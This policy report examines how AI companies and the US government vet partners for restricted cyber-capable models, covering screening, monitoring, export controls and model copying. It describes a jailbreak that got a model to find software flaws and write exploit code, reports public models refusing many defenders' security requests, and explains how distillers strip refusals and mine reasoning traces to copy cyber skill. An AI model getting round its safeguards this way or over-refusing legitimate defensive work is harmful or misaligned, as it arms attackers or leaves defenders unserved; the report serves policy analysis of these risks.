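By default, Anthropic's partners can use their access only for their own organisation's security. In every tier, Anthropic forbids destroying data on a large scale, knocking services offline, causing physical damage, committing extortion and interfering in elections. OpenAI allows work only on systems the partner owns or has explicit permission to test. It also forbids partners to resell Daybreak access or put it into products for their customers, except through a separate partner programme.

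OpenAI's contract puts much of the risk on the partner. Under the August terms, the partner promises that everything in its application is true, and it must report any material change and tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects that someone is misusing its access. OpenAI can suspend the partner without a refund. If someone uses the partner's credentials in breach of the terms and harms a third party, the partner has to cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. A large security firm can probably insure against that liability, but a small hospital might reasonably hesitate to sign.

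Government partners have further conditions. They may use their access only for an approved government mission or for infrastructure that the government has validated as protected, and never for offensive operations. A contractor working for a government agency may not use the access for its own corporate security.

Approving a hospital does not give everyone there access to the restricted model, and a doctor who uses the hospital's account to summarise a paper still gets the ordinary version. On Anthropic's enterprise service, an administrator grants access to particular roles, and Anthropic recommends giving each team only the tier it needs. On its developer console, Anthropic enforces the cap on users by counting seats. If an organisation with Red Team Access exceeds its 75 seats, all its workspaces lose that access until the number comes down. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, and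 on newer models the user has to switch it on for each request.

Both companies warn that even approved users have some requests blocked, and OpenAI tells partners to contact its support staff if a clearly defensive request fails.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Anthropic generally requires everyone in its programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. By default, people also review warnings from its automated systems. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work, so Anthropic can see less of what some partners do.

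OpenAI treats data retention separately from Daybreak approval. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list, and organisations that have OpenAI delete their data must set up a system called Private Safety Processing. The Vanguard USA reports that the new safeguards also include more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour. OpenAI explained in 2025 that when its general monitoring detects activity that looks unsafe, the company may block the answer, send the request to a weaker model or refer the account for enforcement.

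The programme pages omit most of what an outsider would need to judge this monitoring. Anthropic does not say there how long it keeps partners' data. Neither company says what share of conversations people read, how quickly they respond, or how many partners have lost access for misuse.

The pages also set no regular renewal date. Approval continues until the company changes or withdraws it. Anthropic says it may do so at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. New security rules act as a rough substitute for renewal. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic requires Defense Access partners to stop using long-lived keys to connect their programs to the model and to adopt phishing-resistant logins. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October to get hardware keys. These requirements check account security, but not whether the partner still does the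 work it was approved for.

OpenAI has also taken Daybreak Blue away from individuals affected by a technical fault in its own verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would get back in.

### Giving partners the results without the model

A company can avoid much of the vetting if the user never controls the model. Anthropic argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards harm. Someone who can only receive a patch or a security alert has far fewer ways to misuse the model. This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security.

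Anthropic accepts applications from companies that want to build defensive tools whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI has a comparable programme, and its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes approved partners using its models in security products, managed services and client work.

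Such a product could find the hospital's flaw and propose a patch. It would not help the hospital test its workaround, because that requires an attack and the product is designed not to provide one. The managed service fits better because a person at the testing firm can run the exploit.

### The designs behind the programmes

Several features of these programmes began as proposals. In 2024 Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggested serving advanced biology through a separate endpoint, or point of access to the model, with know-your-customer (KYC) checks on its users. Few people need detailed help with pathogens, so a company can run slow, intrusive checks on those few and leave everyone else alone.

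Under Wybitul's finer-grained 2025 scheme, the company sorts the model's possible outputs into categories and decides which verified credentials each category requires. A virologist with a biosafety certificate could then get answers about viral surface proteins, and a penetration tester could get exploits, but neither could get help in the other's field. Anthropic's programme follows the same principle to some extent, because approval changes only the cyber safeguards and the biology safeguards stay on in every tier. The access it planned in June for biomedical researchers would change only the biology safeguards and leave the cyber safeguards on.

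Proponents of differential access, which favours defenders over attackers, set out three approaches in 2025. Under "Promote Access", a developer spreads a low-risk capability as widely as it can, sometimes with subsidies. Under "Manage Access", it gives a riskier capability to users who pass identity checks. Under "Deny by Default", it shares the most dangerous capabilities with only a few defenders, whom it vets rigorously and monitors continuously. The developer chooses an approach by weighing how capable the model is, how safely a defender could use it, and how much depends on that defender's security.

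Current programmes use all three approaches at once. Anyone can ask the public models to review code. Defense Access and Daybreak Blue are managed access, and Specialized Access and GPT-6 Cyber come close to denial by default. The criteria conflict in the hospital's case, because lives depend on its systems but it may be poorly equipped to protect a dangerous tool. One of the 2025 proposals suits the hospital well. The operator of a very capable system would let almost nobody use it directly but would run attack tests for other organisations, much as a testing firm does under a managed service.

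*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* starts from the system instead of the user. It proposes three tiers, to be run by regulators or standards bodies:

| Tier | Purpose | Access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Education and training | Broad, and anonymous if users wish | Open |
| AI for Exploration | Research and development | Registered users, with tighter controls as capability rises | Open or restricted |
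| Frontier AI | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations and purposes, with full logging | Never public |

The proposal assigns each system to a tier using four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people use it, and its declared use and safety record. The system goes into the highest tier that any measure indicates, so a developer could not get a powerful model into the learning tier by calling it a tutor. The proposal suggests small or distilled models for that tier, on the grounds that students don't need the most capable system available.

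This rule, applied strictly, seems to forbid what Anthropic does now. Fable has the same weights as Mythos, so on capability alone both would belong in the top tier, and the public could not use Fable even to write an email. Wybitul's approach avoids this problem by restricting particular outputs. But unlike withholding the whole model from the public, it depends on the company's classifiers working.

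### How many malicious applicants get through?

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its screening checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The programme pages give no error rates, so the numbers in the following example are all invented.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1% of them, or 100, are malicious. The screening catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the legitimate ones. Ten malicious applicants get in, along with 9,405 legitimate ones, while 495 legitimate applicants are left outside. If b is the malicious share of applicants, m the share of malicious applicants the screening misses and f the share of legitimate applicants it wrongly rejects, the malicious share of those admitted is:

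bm / [bm + (1 − b)(1 − f)] = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.9405) ≈ 0.0011

That is about one partner in 940. The result depends heavily on who applies:

| Malicious share of applicants | Malicious applicants admitted | Legitimate applicants rejected | Malicious share of partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | About 500 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1% | 10 | 495 | 1 in 940 |
| 5% | 50 | 475 | 1 in 180 |

Suppose 1% of applicants are malicious, and stricter screening halves the number of them admitted from ten to five but doubles the number of legitimate applicants rejected from 495 to 990. The company then rejects 99 more legitimate applicants for each additional malicious one it stops. That may be worthwhile for a tier that helps attack power grids but not for one that helps with malware analysis, which is a reason to have separate tiers.

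Monitoring gives the company a second chance to catch malicious partners that it missed at admission. Suppose it admitted ten, and monitoring detects 30% of those remaining each month, whom the company removes at the end of the month. After six months, about one is left. Over a year, the ten have a combined total of about 33 months of access, compared with 120 without monitoring.

But monitoring also produces errors. If it wrongly flags 1% of legitimate partners each month, only three of the roughly 97 flags in the first month will be correct. Someone has to investigate every flag, or the company will suspend about 94 innocent partners.

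The example probably overstates the benefit of monitoring in two ways. It treats screening and monitoring as independent, but an attacker who can fake a convincing career in security is likely to be good at making requests look routine. It also measures access in months, but the overnight exploits that Health-ISAC and Quest Diagnostics reported suggest that a review at the end of the month could come too late. Blocking requests as they arrive would help, and some blocks still apply to approved users.

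Screening an organisation also differs from screening the people in it. When Anthropic approves a company for Red Team Access, the company's administrator chooses the users from the team named in the application. An honest company can still employ a dishonest tester, and Anthropic relies largely on the company's background checks to prevent this.

### Who gets left out

Security workers have complained that this vetting favours large organisations. Axios reported in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading public models, so those who can't pass the vetting have few good alternatives.

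The rules themselves exclude some people. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red or for Anthropic's two higher tiers, even if they develop exploits for a living. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic doesn't admit people on its free plan to its programme.

Other people meet the published rules and still fail. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant described being refused after passing the identity check. Support replied that staff could not override or explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. By November, OpenAI let some applicants try again, but support staff still could not overturn a decision or give details of the checks behind it. Keeping those details secret makes it harder for attackers to learn how to pass, but it also leaves honest applicants with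 no idea what to fix.

Security researchers also complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. Attackers can use open-weight models without guardrails, while researchers on the lower tier are limited by what the company's model refuses to do. The disadvantage exists only if the open model is good enough for the attack, which may well be the case for many ordinary attacks.

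The companies have responded partly by creating easier routes to access. Anthropic lets open-source maintainers, independent researchers and bug bounty hunters apply for Defense Access as individuals. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers, and can show public information about its services and evidence of recent work. Anthropic also points out that nobody needs approval for everyday security tasks such as reviewing code and patching known problems.

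OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered funding. In *Daybreak*, OpenAI advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. In *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, it invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to seek subsidised access, but warns that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, after giving $4 million in direct donations through Glasswing. It planned to begin with a few larger grants, so a volunteer who maintains one widely used library is more likely to benefit through an intermediary than to receive a grant.

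These replies work better for maintainers than for independent exploit developers. Maintainers mostly need to find and fix flaws, which the lower tiers and the scanning products support, and credits help with the cost. Independent researchers who need to prove that a flaw is exploitable face an eligibility rule, which credits don't help them meet. They can join a firm, start one and wait a year, or use an open-weight model, which requires no vetting.

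## Who should decide which partners are trusted?

Until June 2026, AI companies decided for themselves who could use their restricted models. The US government then began to take part in that decision. It set up a voluntary review of new models, took two Anthropic models offline, and drew up a list of trusted partners that it had not published as of September. As of early December, companies still handle applications to their own programmes, but it is unclear how much say the government has over early access to new models.

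The government has a good claim to some role because it knows more about threats than the companies do. But outsiders can't check whether it chooses partners fairly, which is a serious weakness in how it has used that role so far.

### The June executive order

In the spring, White House officials were already considering a role for the government. Some wanted it to see new models first but have no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cites the New York Times.

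The order President Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is close to that idea. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber skill to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to select the trusted partners who will get the model early. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026).

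The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", although news reports usually describe them as coming before its public release. The Congressional Research Service reads the order the same way in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A hospital already in a company's programme could therefore wait up to a month for a new model along with everyone else. The order's threshold also depends only on cyber skill, so the order creates no similar process for choosing partners for a biology model.

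Trump also used the order to tell homeland security officials to make it easier for defenders such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. But a legal commentary on Mondaq warned that taking part could become nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny. Anthropic came under severe scrutiny of this kind ten days after Trump signed the order.

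### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered it by letter to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

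Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that his letter mentioned no change for Fable. Although Mythos has fewer safeguards, the government could know exactly who would be using it, while anyone could open a Fable account. The approval covered a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, whereas about 200 firms had been using Mythos models through Project Glasswing earlier in the month.

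On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter, which told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either one. By then the government had also stepped in at OpenAI, so access to the three models changed several times within a month:

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
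|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Everyone | A few Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet released |
| 26 June | Nobody | Some US organisations approved | About 20 customers |
| 1 July | Everyone | Some US organisations, with others under discussion | About 20 customers |
| 9 July | Everyone | No new announcement | Everyone |

### Did Fable pose a distinct risk?

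The government said it was concerned that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Its letter gave no details, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic replied that this gave attackers nothing new. It tried the same tasks on other models and found that weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It doubts that any developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and it argued that no leading company could release anything if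 one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model.

Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but security experts outside the company agreed. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those other public models already posed. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press story, quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action.

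This is good evidence about the reported bypass but weaker evidence about future ones. Fable has the same weights as Mythos, so a more serious jailbreak could give the public the skills that Anthropic reserves for partners. Anthropic expects someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. An official could reasonably worry about that risk even if the Amazon findings were harmless.

However, that worry applied equally when Anthropic released Fable, and the government had helped test the safeguards beforehand. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISI) agree that the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Unless the government had undisclosed evidence, the Amazon report seems a weak reason for withdrawing the model so suddenly.

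Anthropic trained a new classifier to settle the matter. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The dispute might have been easier to resolve if Anthropic had removed the skill from the public version instead of blocking it. A bypass would then have exposed much less, and the government could have checked the removal with a relearning test.

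Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft criteria are how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale could give officials a clearer threshold for acting, although the companies drafting it would also be judged by it.

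### About twenty approved customers

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol to everyone on 26 June. At the administration's request, it instead gave the model to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. Sol is OpenAI's general model, so everyone else had to wait to use it even for work unrelated to security.

Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing these customers. The Associated Press and Bloomberg reported that the administration had approved them. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government they were participating. If OpenAI chose the customers and only gave officials their names, it kept much more control than if officials could reject them.

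OpenAI said Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold, though it acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools. It accepted the limited release as a temporary step but said this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default". The public launch came only 13 days later, but OpenAI was objecting to the precedent, and within weeks there were reports that the government wanted a permanent role.

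### The unpublished list

Citing two people familiar with the matter, CNBC reported on 17 July that the Trump administration was now dictating which companies could use the latest models (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, notes that the White House also calls participation voluntary.

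It is also unclear which part of the government would choose the partners. Days earlier, the White House had launched a programme called Gold Eagle. Stanciuc (2026) describes it as a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws, ranks them and coordinates the fixes, which is the job set out in the June order. But Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, describes it as a central body with authority over which partners get new models. The order doesn't give the clearinghouse that authority, though officials may have added it later.

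In early August, the administration went over its model review framework with the leading AI companies. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country can't regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, its thresholds, or who the trusted partners were.

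Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, also asked the administration to explain what they called its "unpredictable approach". Their letter cited the Anthropic directive and the limits on GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026).

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The same month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported widespread confusion about the trusted-partner programme and said membership may be among the most sought-after in corporate America. A hospital applying to Anthropic or OpenAI can read the entry requirements, but the White House has published none for its own list.

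### Where things stand in December

In the autumn, the White House put more emphasis on companies supervising themselves. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord promising internal controls, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts this lighter approach with the June order. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), from the law firm Baker Botts, points out that the accord has no formal means of enforcement.

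Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report, gives a deadline of the end of December for hiring an outside auditor and a target of the end of January 2027 for the board committees' first reviews. The reported commitments concern how companies control their own models, and the article does not mention the partner list. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February.

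The administration does not appear to have announced that it has ended, published or replaced the list. Anthropic and OpenAI continue to admit people to their security programmes under their own rules. It is uncertain whether a company could give its next powerful model to a partner the White House opposed, and the Fable episode would make most companies reluctant to try.

### What companies and officials know

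Companies have strong practical reasons to keep making this decision. They know what their models can do, see how partners use them and can close an account as soon as they notice misuse. A government official would usually have to get this information from the company.

But companies also make money from the partners they choose. CNBC noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had often included major enterprise customers in their early access programmes. This doesn't prove favouritism, since large software firms write code that hospitals and banks depend on, and fixing that code protects everyone who uses it. Still, a company with limited capacity has a commercial reason to admit a large customer before a small hospital.

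The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes the most detailed case for a bigger federal role. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that developers have a limited view of the threats, while the government has classified intelligence and knows which systems its agencies and critical infrastructure depend on. Glasswing's launch partners included 12 major technology firms, but federal agencies and infrastructure operators appeared to be less involved. The programme also left out software that the government writes for itself, which only the government can fix.

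Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also argue that admitting more defenders isn't enough, because many lack the staff or money to use a restricted model. Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a hospital could be approved but unable to afford it. They want the government to negotiate agreements with developers that guarantee important defenders access to both the best models and cheaper ones. They also want developers, national laboratories and infrastructure operators to build systems that suggest other protections when patching is impractical, which would help the hospital with the flawed records software.

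This is mainly an argument for giving more defenders access to restricted models, and much less one for keeping a secret list of approved companies. An earlier memo from the think tank IAPS, *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, gave the government supporting jobs, such as testing models, writing guidance and offering incentives, and left the choice of partners to developers.

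The government has conflicts of interest too. The NSA, whose director decides which models the order covers, both defends American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones. It may want a powerful cyber model for its own operations, and it might prefer that some flaws stay unfixed.

### Licensing without a licensing law

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. The June order rules out mandatory licensing, but after the government took Fable offline, any request to a developer carried an implied threat. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the Anthropic directive. Conner says that when the administration later cleared the model for a wide launch, it was in effect approving a release.

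He worries most about what an administration could do with this power in secret. It could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic one. It could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Or it could demand changes to what a model says as a condition of releasing it. This last possibility raises a civil-liberties problem, because officials could restrict what millions of people read without passing a law that anyone could challenge in court.

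Conner works for a progressive think tank that opposes Trump, and these examples are hypothetical. He does not identify a partner that officials accepted or rejected for political reasons. But if officials had done this, the secrecy of the list would make it very hard to find out. He also has some grounds for suspicion, since the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when the Commerce Department acted against the company, and Trump had issued an order against "woke AI".

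Some of Trump's allies were also uneasy. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned in late June that restricting access to the best American models would undermine the country's strategy of winning through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Yet two weeks earlier he had accused Anthropic of releasing Fable recklessly, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

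The government can act fast. It got both models taken offline the day it sent its letter, and that speed would be valuable if a public model were helping people attack hospitals. But correcting a mistake took much longer. Fable's users waited more than two weeks, and even the first security teams approved for Mythos 5 waited two weeks, though they could still use Anthropic's older models.

Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to define the power and to require disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic similarly believes that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

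### Could an independent body do it?

An independent body could avoid some of these conflicts because it would not sell models or run for election. It could also publish its criteria, give rejected applicants a reason and hear appeals. OpenAI's support staff can't explain or overturn failed identity checks, and the White House has not published a way to appeal its choices. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a similar role for regulators or standards bodies, though it is mostly about assigning AI systems to tiers.

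But such a body would need classified information about threats and close access to the models, so it would depend on the government and companies it was supposed to be independent of. It could also be slow, and a hospital with an unpatched server can't wait for a committee to meet. The auditors promised under the September accord would be a weak substitute, because the companies hire them and their task is to check internal controls, not the choice of partners.

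It may be better to divide the work. The government is in the best position to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to restrict and to stop a release briefly in an emergency. Companies could process applications, since they are faster, provided that their rules are public. An independent reviewer could hear complaints about both. The hospital would get a quick answer from the company and could complain to the reviewer if the answer seemed wrong.

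### Partners in other countries

Even a fair process under US law would leave foreign defenders dependent on American decisions. Before the June directive, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of healthcare, power and water. The directive barred these organisations from using Mythos 5, though it did not affect the older models. The European Union was also seeking access to Mythos to study the model's implications.

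The G7 countries took up the problem at their summit in France a few days later. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters story, cites diplomats who said leaders had discussed giving "trusted partners", which could have been countries or companies, access to advanced American models. Much of the discussion was with Lutnick, whose department had issued the directive. The White House said only that it was in contact with its allies and was still dealing with its security concerns about Anthropic's model.

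No G7 agreement on access appears to have followed. The United States lifted the export controls itself two weeks later, and people abroad could use Fable again from 1 July. Anthropic no longer needed an export licence for Mythos 5, but it said on 30 June that it was still working with the government to extend access to its international Glasswing partners. A hospital abroad could therefore meet all of Anthropic's requirements and still have to wait for the US government. Because the June directive took effect immediately, any foreign hospital that relies on Mythos also has to be ready to lose it without warning.

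## Can outsiders copy a restricted capability from a model's answers?

Outsiders can copy some of a model's general skills, such as coding, by training their own model on its answers. American companies and security agencies accuse several Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. No public account appears to document anyone copying a restricted dual-use capability this way. But a copier may be able to train a model that can write exploits without collecting any. OpenAI has some evidence that a teacher model's work on ordinary coding and defensive security also passes on cyber skill, and safeguards are designed to allow that work.

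### What a copier collects

An outsider usually sees only a model's written answers, not the probabilities behind them. To copy the model, the outsider sends it many prompts, saves the replies and fine-tunes their own model on them. Doing this without the developer's permission is called adversarial distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the copy's abilities depend partly on how many answers the outsider can get and how much compute they have for training.

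Someone copying a model can reuse one expensive answer many times, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters in an investigation that The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* in November 2026. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, built 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

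The stronger model can also judge the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, using Claude this way. A single mark out of ten contains almost no knowledge, but thousands of marks steer the student towards work that the stronger model rates highly. Some copiers use the stronger model mainly to write questions, collecting tens of thousands of tasks for their student to practise on.

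### What the hidden reasoning adds

Many models write a reasoning trace before they answer. Developers usually hide the trace or show only a summary, partly because the trace is such good training data.

Suppose the hospital's security team asks a model whether they have to fix a newly published flaw tonight. The model replies that the flaw is urgent because outsiders can reach the server, and recommends a patch. Before answering, it may have considered several ways into the system, rejected two that would not work, and noticed a setting that makes another possible. The final answer teaches a student model that flaws like this are urgent, but the reasoning trace also teaches it how to work out whether an attack would succeed.

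The security firm Xint makes a similar point in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. Raw reasoning includes abandoned approaches and corrections that a final answer leaves out. A student model will make mistakes too, and those corrections give it examples of how to recover.

### Why the copy can lose the safeguards

Classifiers and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, so training on a model's answers can't reproduce them. Refusals do appear in the answers, and a student model trained on enough of them would probably learn to refuse. But someone copying the model to get useful answers has good reason to remove the refusals from the training data.

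Anthropic therefore considers it unlikely that an illicitly distilled model will keep the original's safeguards. The copy's developer can add its own refusal training and classifiers, but the original developer can't control whether it does. If the copier publishes the weights, anyone can remove whatever protections it added.

The safeguards do limit what the copier can collect. If the public model refuses to write exploits, the copier can't collect examples of them without a jailbreak that works thousands of times. The copier's success therefore depends mostly on how much a student model can learn about attacks from the answers the developer allows.

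### OpenAI's two students

On 20 November 2026, OpenAI described an internal experiment on part of this question in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. OpenAI wanted to know how much additional cyber capability a student model would gain from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. Each training run began with the same pretrained student. In some runs, the student learned from what a user normally sees, which is the teacher's final responses, summaries of its reasoning and its interactions with tools. In others, the student had access to the exact traces.

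The teacher's work consisted of programming and defensive security tasks, as OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports. The students first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learned to imitate the teacher's examples, and later through reinforcement learning. The results after the two stages were different:

| When OpenAI compared the students | Which one did better |
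|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | Usually the student with the exact traces |
| After reinforcement learning, with the most compute tested | The student with the exact traces |
| After reinforcement learning, with less compute | The student with only the visible material |

Compute here means the computation the student may use while working on a task. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the tests as cybersecurity benchmarks and mentions that the advantage persisted at higher compute budgets, but omits the reversal at lower ones. Neither news report gives the size of any difference.

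The reversal matters because a serious copier would probably not stop after fine-tuning. The student with the exact traces may have learned to reason at length, which helps if it has room to finish but hurts otherwise. If so, the traces would be most valuable to a well-funded attacker who can let the model work on one target for a long time.

According to OKdiario, OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. The results fit that conclusion only in some conditions. They give much less support to the idea that hiding the traces prevents a skill from being copied, since the student trained without them performed better at lower budgets. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to hide the traces, because they would help competitors improve ordinary products too.

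### Can harmless answers teach an attack?

Alongside the experiment, OpenAI makes the broader claim that a second model trained on many of its models' harmless outputs, such as help with coding and defensive security, "may learn skills that also apply to offensive cybersecurity tasks". This would be a serious problem for a public version that relies on safeguards. The copier could ask for code reviews and bug fixes like any other customer, without a jailbreak or a partner's login, and no individual request would be worth blocking.

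The experiment gives this claim some support. Both students learned from harmless tasks, but the one that saw more of the teacher's thinking usually did better on the cyber tests after fine-tuning. So the teacher's work on harmless tasks must have contained something useful for those tests.

But the visible answers were the baseline, so the comparison doesn't show how much cyber skill a student gets from those answers alone. To measure that, OpenAI would have to compare its students with the same pretrained model before it had learned anything from the teacher. Another control would be a student trained on an equal amount of the teacher's mathematics. If that student improved just as much on the cyber tests, the gain would come from better general reasoning, and leaving security topics out of the public version's answers would not prevent it.

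Other evidence supports OpenAI's claim. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper on how far OpenAI's training methods could raise the risks of an open-weight model, notes that fine-tuning for harmless skills in science or cybersecurity could produce dangerous capability as a by-product. Claude Opus 5, for example, became much better at writing exploits without deliberate security training, although no copying was involved.

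The last step is also easier for exploit writing, because a computer can check whether an exploit works. A copier could use harmless answers to make its student a strong programmer, then improve its attacking skills through reinforcement learning, without ever getting an exploit from the teacher. Checking a biological design usually takes laboratory work, so a student has no equally easy way to practise. Specific facts about pathogens are also hard to learn from answers to unrelated homework questions. Harmless answers therefore probably pose a greater risk for cyber skill than for biology.

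Removing the restricted skill from the public version would help somewhat. If the public version can't write exploits, its code reviews can't pass on knowledge of how to write them. But it would still have to be good at programming, and an outsider could copy that skill from its answers.

How much a copier gains also depends on what it could learn elsewhere. If an open-weight model is nearly as good at programming, the copier can use that model's answers without breaking anyone's terms of service, and blocking the copier from the public version would achieve little.

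### What Anthropic saw in its logs

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers that spread the traffic over large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

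| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it was after | Anthropic's grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure, and timing that matched MiniMax's public product plans |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use and vision | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
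| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and safe rewordings of politically sensitive answers | Request data that led to specific researchers |

Of the three campaigns, MiniMax's accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek's for less than 1%. But DeepSeek's included prompts meant to make Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and such exchanges may each be more useful.

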